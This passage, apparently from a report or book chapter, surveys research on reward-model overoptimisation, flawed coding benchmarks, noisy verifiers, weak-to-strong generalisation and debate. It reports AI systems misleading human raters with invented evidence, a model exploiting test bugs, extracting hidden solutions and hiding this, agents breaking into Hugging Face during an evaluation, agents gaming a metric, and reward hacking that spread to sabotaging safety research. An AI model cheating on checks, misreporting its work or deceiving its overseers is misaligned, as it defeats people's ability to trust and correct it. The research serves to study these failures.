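The initial policy scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's mistakes then reduce it. Both constants differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they later tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

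Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. The table uses invented constants, with $\beta = 0.2$ for both curves, $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ for RL.

| Distance $d$ | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | Out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
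| 12 | Out of reach | 1.24 |
| 20 | Out of reach | 0.02 |

With these constants, best-of-n does best when it chooses among about 1,400 answers. Reaching $d = 4$ would take 24 million answers per question and undo more than a third of the gain. RL can go much further, and by $d = 20$ it has lost nearly everything it gained. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell that the gain has already peaked.

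Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In RL, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size, so almost all of the benefit of a larger model came through $\beta$. Small reductions matter because $\beta$ appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak's position. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 7.4 to 10.3 and increases its height by a quarter. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance.

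Making the policy larger had little effect on how much optimisation the score withstood. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

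### Why quality falls

A proxy with purely random errors would not produce these curves. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but an answer 4 points above average on the proxy is still better, on average, than one 2 points above, so further optimisation would not be expected to lower quality.

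Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score length itself. RL then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the reward model still gives them higher scores even though the extra length has stopped helping. Karpathy predicted the same failure for his imaginary Go program.

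Training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit people's comparisons can also overoptimise, even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the same RL curve describes these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

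### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The average improvement $\Delta$ over the initial policy cannot exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

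where $K$ is the KL divergence that training is allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given question.

The safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of $\log N$, so the best of a million is not much better than the best of a thousand. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no information about any others. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't produce any improvement that the comparisons support, and it risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

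To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. That 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The fit explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A curve that grows with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to $M$, which explained 57%. The experiments only selected and reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, and involved no human raters or RL runs.

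Self-play in Go isn't limited to a fixed dataset in this way. Each game AlphaGo Zero played added a new, correct result from positions the current policy was reaching.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In all these experiments, the gold model is right by definition. Human raters can be wrong, so with them there is a second gap, between what they approve and what is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap on tasks with known answers.

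In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each group judged answers to 250 questions. The answers came from a model before and after RLHF, and the judges didn't know which version had written them.

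Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

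| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there comes from wrong answers becoming more persuasive.

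After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on the tests they wrote, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, down from 58% for the earlier model's attempt.

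Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. RL doesn't always have this effect, either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models for true correctness, their answers improved and people approved far fewer of the wrong ones than after ordinary RLHF. People became better at judging the programs, but on the reading task they often chose "not sure" because the model's explanations were so unconvincing.

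These were small models by today's standards, and the time limits were tight. Experts with an hour per answer would presumably catch more. But many of the ratings developers collect come from people who spend even less time, and a developer who spot-checks a few answers may also be fooled.

### Test suites as proxies

A program computed the programming reward in that experiment, so the failure is evidence against programmed checks as much as against human judgement. The experiment also used tests to determine whether code was actually correct, about 34 per problem on average. Rewarding code for passing tests therefore misled people when the reward used two easy tests, but improved the code when it used all of them.

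Professional test suites have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems taken from open-source projects. A model is given a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). In most of the flawed problems, the tests rejected correct work. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Another set of tests covered three separate faults when the description mentioned only one. The rate for the whole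 benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for its model.

Tests like these reward a model for remembering the original fix. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model used its memory of the project's release notes to identify a setting that the tests required but the description left out.

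OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written.

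Some of the tests here also accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. This fault is the more dangerous one for training because it rewards bad work. In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3%. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, about 8% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be honest work that happened to satisfy a strict test, but we can't tell how many from the score alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

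### Passing without solving

Even a sound test is unreliable if a model can cheat on it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

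| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it also tried to hide what it had done. METR could choose among the three rows because it had identified the cheating, but a training program that uses only the final score always uses the last row.

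In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and in separate evaluations it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code meant for safety research, though nothing in its training had rewarded either behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The experiment shows that this can happen,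 but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where they worked.

Programmed rewards can also produce a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

### Errors that training can tolerate

Most checkers make mistakes, and some of those mistakes do little harm. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two rates. The false positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that it rejects a right one. If the true reward $R^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward $\tilde{R}$ that the checker gives is

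$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so learning is slower but still favours right answers.

Programs that compare final answers often produce false negatives. For example, a program may reject 12/36 when the stored answer is 1/3. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers such a program marked wrong were right.

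If a developer knows both rates, a simple formula removes the bias on average:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

In the example, an accepted answer now earns 1.5 and a rejected one −0.17, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. DeepSeek's method rescales the rewards within each group, which would completely undo this correction, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected value straight to the update.

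They also developed a correction that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. On mathematics problems, training with either correction worked nearly as well as training with an error-free checker.

The formulas assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, which is no longer true once some trick makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models used as checkers accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

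Suppose such a phrase gets half of all wrong answers past the checker in the example, and the policy solves a hard problem one time in ten. An ordinary attempt earns 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.16 on average. A wrong answer with the phrase earns 0.5 on average, about three times as much, so RL will train the policy to use the phrase. The checker's average error rate on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections also held up under some kinds of uneven noise, but acknowledge that the formulas can't remove all the bias when error rates depend on the answer.

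### Fresh labels, limits and better checks

Collecting new comparisons during training is the most direct way to fix a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers. It prevented persistent reward hacking in the Atari experiments, where frozen reward models failed. From their RL curve, Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced stages should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With the invented constants and $d = 7.4$, four stages would add about 2.1 to the earlier peak of 1.48. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

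New labels help only if the raters can see what is wrong with the answers. In the reading task's comparison, people approved about two thirds of the RLHF-trained model's wrong answers. Training the next reward model on their labels would have taught it that most of those answers were good.

Another remedy is to limit how far training goes, which is the purpose of RLHF's usual penalty. Liu and colleagues write the objective with this penalty as

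$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before RL, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the new policy closer to it. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The policy stayed on the same curve and came to rest sooner, so a good choice of $\tau$ could leave it near the peak but couldn't raise the peak. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

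To choose the limit, a developer needs some evidence, other than the proxy, of where the peak is. KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger, because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour. The limit also restricts improvement, and a penalty for leaving its starting policy would have kept AlphaGo Zero close to random play.

Developers can repair a test suite by adding missing cases, dropping requirements for function names that the task never mentions, and removing stored solutions from the environment. When a policy exploited a reward with several components, Verma made the reward depend on correctness. But finding the faults takes skilled people. Five engineers reviewed each suspect SWE-bench Pro task, and they found more cases of insufficient testing than the AI agents did. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade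 holistically, so the score again depends on human judgement.

Learned judges and programmed checks both fail under optimisation pressure, but their errors differ. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers people compared, and it also misses whatever the raters could not see. A test suite doesn't degrade with distance, but it has faults of its own, namely the cases its author left out and any access it gives the policy to the expected answers. A policy may train for a long time without finding these faults, but once it finds one, RL exploits it as readily as a reward model's errors. A developer who notices can often write a test that closes the gap, whereas when all the raters share a mistake, nothing shows the developer where to look. The rules of Go and the proof checker Lean leave the smallest gap, because passing their check is the same as winning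 the game or proving the formal statement.

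## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check

Few kinds of work can be checked as reliably as a game of Go or a proof in Lean. This matters less if what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Skill might transfer, so that a model trained on proofs also gets better at judging business plans. A model trained to admit its mistakes in code might also admit them in medical advice, which would be a transfer of honesty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defines honesty as reporting what one believes to be true, which is different from being right.

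Researchers cannot score a model's work on tasks that nobody can check, so they substitute tasks with known answers. They hide some or all of the answers during training and use the hidden ones only to score the result.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of a system that has outgrown its supervisors. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling for its performance. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards that ceiling:

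$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. A student that scores 63% has a PGR of 10%. One that copies all of the supervisor's mistakes scores 60%, so its PGR is 0%.

In nearly every test, the student outperformed its supervisor, a result called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Burns and colleagues explain that the student, a large model, has learned from so much text that it may be able to tell good code from bad before anyone labels an example, so the labels only need to bring out that ability. The supervisor's mistakes were also hard to copy, and larger students copied fewer of them.

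How much of the gap the student recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
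| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the answers without the preferences added 10 to 20 points |

The last row matters most for RLHF because reward models are trained to predict preferences. Leike, a co-author, takes the result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. He expects human labels to leave much of the models' ability unused once the models' knowledge exceeds their raters'. The experiment also stopped before the RL stage, where training would have pushed a policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

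When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR for the reward models and 15 for the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The supervisor must be fairly accurate, its confidence must roughly match its accuracy, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

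The confidence remedy rewards the student for being sure of its answer even when the label disagrees. This helps if the student already favors the right answer, but it reinforces the error if the student favors a wrong one.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that their small models may be a poor stand-in for people. A large language model learns from human writing and becomes very good at predicting what people will say, including their common mistakes, but it gets no such practice at predicting small models.

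Suppose raters wrongly believe that a famous saying comes from Einstein. A large model may have learned both the popular belief and the real source. It can fit the raters' labels perfectly by learning to answer as a person would, so training rewards it for giving the popular answer instead of the correct one. A small model's error on the same question would probably not match any pattern from the large model's earlier training. The PGR figures may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work, especially where raters share a mistake.

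The other difference is that the student's training text probably contained many human-level answers to similar questions, so it had already seen examples of the skill that the labels were meant to draw out. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to read. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had an old image classifier, AlexNet, label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model did much better than AlexNet, so the effect does not always depend on having seen the answers.

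### Better methods, found with the answers in hand

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported a large improvement on chat preferences, where the 2023 methods had done worst. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then ran their own experiments for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

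One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, based on the supervisor's confidence and the student's own predictions before training. It replaces each label with a probability, trains the student on these probabilities, and then repeats the estimate with the improved student. This method alone recovered 78%.

The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked and learn the PGR of each one. Computing PGR requires the correct answers, so nobody could run the same search on a task people can't check. A better test is whether the finished methods work on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports this test for two methods, with only their settings adjusted. The best method reached a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The other reached 75% on mathematics but made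 performance on code worse.

When Wen and colleagues tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they measured the model's initial preferences too crudely. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. In some other entries, the agents gamed the test, for example by choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem and ignoring the supervisor.

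Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train models to judge "fuzzier" work, such as how well a research project is planned. Those methods would have to work in fields where nobody can measure their PGR, and the results on code and Sonnet 4 show that success in one setting only weakly predicts success in another.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model supervises a stronger one by commenting on its answers instead of labelling them. The stronger model revises its answers and learns from the process. This improved results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. The weak model doesn't have to solve the task, and the strong model can presumably ignore a bad comment more easily than a bad label.

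*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied RL with few examples or unreliable rewards. Whether a model's improvement extended to new problems depended largely on its state before RL. Some models quickly reached a high reward by giving right answers that their reasoning did not support, and these models had memorised more than they had learned. Training them on written-out reasoning before RL made their improvement extend to new problems.

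### From easy problems to hard ones

People who label hard problems badly may still label easy ones well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether good labels on easy problems are enough. It used competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, giving the models solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

To transfer the ability to judge solutions, they trained a grader on easy problems to classify each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then used it to score attempts at hard problems. The solution to a hard problem may consist of many steps that each resemble a step in an easy one, so the grader is more likely to succeed on hard problems than a model that has to find the whole solution.

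The grader helped most when it chose among many attempts. Sun and colleagues took a vote among the attempts' answers, weighting each by the grader's score. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. In a programming test, a grader trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each task. The share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% with one attempt to 10.7%.

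The RL results are less impressive than they first appear, because almost all of the improvement came on problems like those with human solutions. A model trained with the easy-problem grader scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier system that had used all five levels. RL raised the model's score on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on hard problems only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of some 260.

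In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from how thousands of language models had performed on it, using the Elo curve with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two players' ratings. They sorted each of six question sets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. On distant levels it helped less and sometimes made the model worse.

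Kordi and colleagues trained models by imitation and did not test graders, so their results do not directly contradict those of Sun and colleagues. But they found that how hard people consider a question has little to do with how hard it is for models, which is a problem for any plan that relies on people to label the easy cases. In one set of mathematics problems, the number of reasoning steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models. The questions that people can label reliably may therefore be scattered across the range of difficulty for models, or missing from the part of that range where labels would help most.

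Changing a task's form can affect transfer more than changing its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and found that most training methods also helped on larger ones. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was almost zero or negative, although training in two stages on suitable data restored much of it. A proof and a business plan surely differ more from each other than two representations of the same procedure do.

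### Between mathematics and conversation

The DeepSeek-R1 results suggested that RL on checkable problems does little for everyday requests, but its developers changed the data and the rewards together. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Every run used the same RL algorithm and 5,000 questions, which were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a program or model that compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model that was not given the known answer.

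The table gives averages of the scores they report, over five tests of mathematics and science, two of code and two of conversation.

| Questions | Reward | Maths and science | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | None | 39.4 | 51.3 | 15.4 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 45.3 | 72.0 | 47.1 |
| Many fields | Answer check | 44.1 | 73.2 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 45.4 | 69.4 | 50.1 |
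| Many fields | Reward model | 45.5 | 67.1 | 60.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 46.3 | 69.4 | 70.3 |

Training on checked mathematics produced 58% of the improvement in conversation that training on chat produced. A model trained only on chat requests did as well in mathematics and science as one trained on checked mathematics, and nearly as well in code. The mathematics-trained model still did better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

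Conversation scores improved further only when training combined a reward model with open-ended questions. Another model, trained with answer checks on 46 times as many questions, scored no higher in conversation than the runs with answer checks in the table. The pattern was the same for a model with eight billion parameters. Chat training after mathematics preserved mathematical skill, but the reverse order reduced one conversation score from 61.2 to 52.2.

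These results fit the idea that RL mostly draws out what a model has already learned. The model made most of its gains in mathematics and code with only 1,000 chat requests, too few to teach either subject. Yin and colleagues checked whether it had just learned to format its answers properly, and found that it made fewer reasoning errors.

The experiment is weaker evidence about conversation than about mathematics. An AI judge scored the conversations, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. A second judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models it compared in the same order. Neither judge could establish whether advice was true or useful, so "better at conversation" here means that an AI judge scored the answers higher. The runs were also short, at about 61,000 answers each compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit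 the reward model's mistakes.

### Rubrics and graded proofs

Developers can try to make fuzzy work more checkable instead of hoping for transfer. One way is to have experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model can apply to any number of answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that rewrites people's questions before a search engine looks for documents. The work came from Vanguard, an investment company, where a good rewrite may depend on regulations and in-house terms.

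Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. Bansal and colleagues condensed the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, keeps the important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. A language model scores each criterion $s_c$ as 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combines the scores with weights $w_c$ that add up to 1:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \sum_c w_c\, \frac{s_c}{2}$$

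With equal weights, scores of 2, 2, 1 and 2 give a reward of 0.875. Before training, the researchers compared the scores with expert grades they had kept back.

A graded reward also helps because, under DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If the model succeeds one time in ten and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. With a rubric, some failures score higher than others. In the experiment, 44% of groups contained different rewards, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6%.

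Despite its title, the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so its tasks were checkable. Part of the reward depended on whether the retrieved documents contained those answers. The result shows that a rubric can make a sparse check easier to learn from, but leaves open how well a rubric works on its own.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean cannot check. The grader learned from expert marks to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Because it could give the right score while inventing faults, another model checked whether the faults were real. DeepSeek then trained a separate model to write proofs, with the grader's score as the reward. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for identifying a real fault than for claiming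 that a faulty proof was correct.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the combined verdicts as labels for training a better grader. The model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the approach worked for competition proofs. But like extra votes from human raters, repeated grading can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time, and the next grader will learn it.

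### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

The same model therefore produced both formal proofs that Lean can check and informal proofs. A mathematician only has to check the statement of a formally proved theorem, but a specialist has to read all of an informal proof, and each topic has few specialists. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is interesting, which is a large part of what mathematicians judge.

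Researchers could use the release to measure transfer by formalising a random sample of the remaining manuscripts. The share that passed Lean's check would show how reliable the model is where no program has checked its work. That share would probably be lower than for the results already formalised, partly because of how those results were selected. Whoever chose them may have picked the easier proofs, and a false result can never get a Lean proof.

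### Evidence on honesty

Nearly all of these experiments measure skill. A student could get the same PGR of 50% whether it can't work out the remaining answers or can but gives the answers its supervisor would have given.

Some researchers try to find out what a model believes without using labeled data. One method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and similar methods have performed as well as training on correct labels, because the model's earlier training on text supplies the missing supervision. The method assumes that truth is the most prominent pattern in the data.

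Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Methods that had found the right solutions without the remark did worse with it, because some of them followed the character's opinion. On statements by politicians, most methods detected political leaning more readily than truth, even when the question was about truth.

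They also tried a truth detector trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Neither this transfer nor any of the label-free methods performed reliably, and combining them helped only partly. Real data that people can't check may well contain such patterns, and people would not know which ones to remove. The experiment comes closer to testing honesty than the others, but it tests whether researchers can extract the truth from a model, not whether the model provides the truth on its own.

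Dishonesty learned on checkable tasks can spread to other behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more willing to sabotage safety research. There is less evidence that good conduct spreads. DeepSeek rewarded its proof-writing model for admitting faults, but only in proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic described a follow-up in which Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These benchmarks can only cover deception that their designers know how to recognise.

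Leike argues that the two kinds of transfer are closely linked, and that drawing out a model's full ability would do much to prevent deception. Developers use models to supply rewards and to monitor other models. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor that uses all its ability should catch it in a model of similar size. He adds that a model working as hard as it can on its task has no capacity left for plotting.

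Leike concedes that a model could behave well on most tasks and only rarely act against its users. Tests of average performance often miss this. A model that deceives its users once in 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without deceiving anyone, so testers would usually find nothing even if they could recognise every deception. They could not recognise every deception on tasks that nobody can check, so Leike's argument depends on a monitor whose own honesty on those tasks is equally hard to test.

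## Whether weak judges with AI help can assess stronger systems

A developer who uses one model to monitor another still needs somebody to decide whether the monitor is right, and that person may know less about the task than either model. Debate, consultancy and AI-written critiques are meant to help that person. Researchers test these methods on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They give the arguing side an advantage, such as a text the judge can't read or a more capable model, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer. To interpret the result, they also need to know how often the judge is right without help, and how often the judge is right with access to everything the arguing side has.

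In *consultancy*, one system argues unopposed for an answer while the judge asks it questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge. The experiments are harsher than ordinary use because the consultant normally has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time.

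### Judges who cannot read the story

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from 2023, reports the first benefit from debate on a realistic task. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debating team, took turns debating and judging. For each question about a science fiction story of roughly 6,300 tokens, the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

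After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability for the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the charge for extra rounds, certainty in the right answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and giving the right answer only 10% scores −3.3. Judges did best on average by reporting what they really believed and stopping once another round was unlikely to change it.

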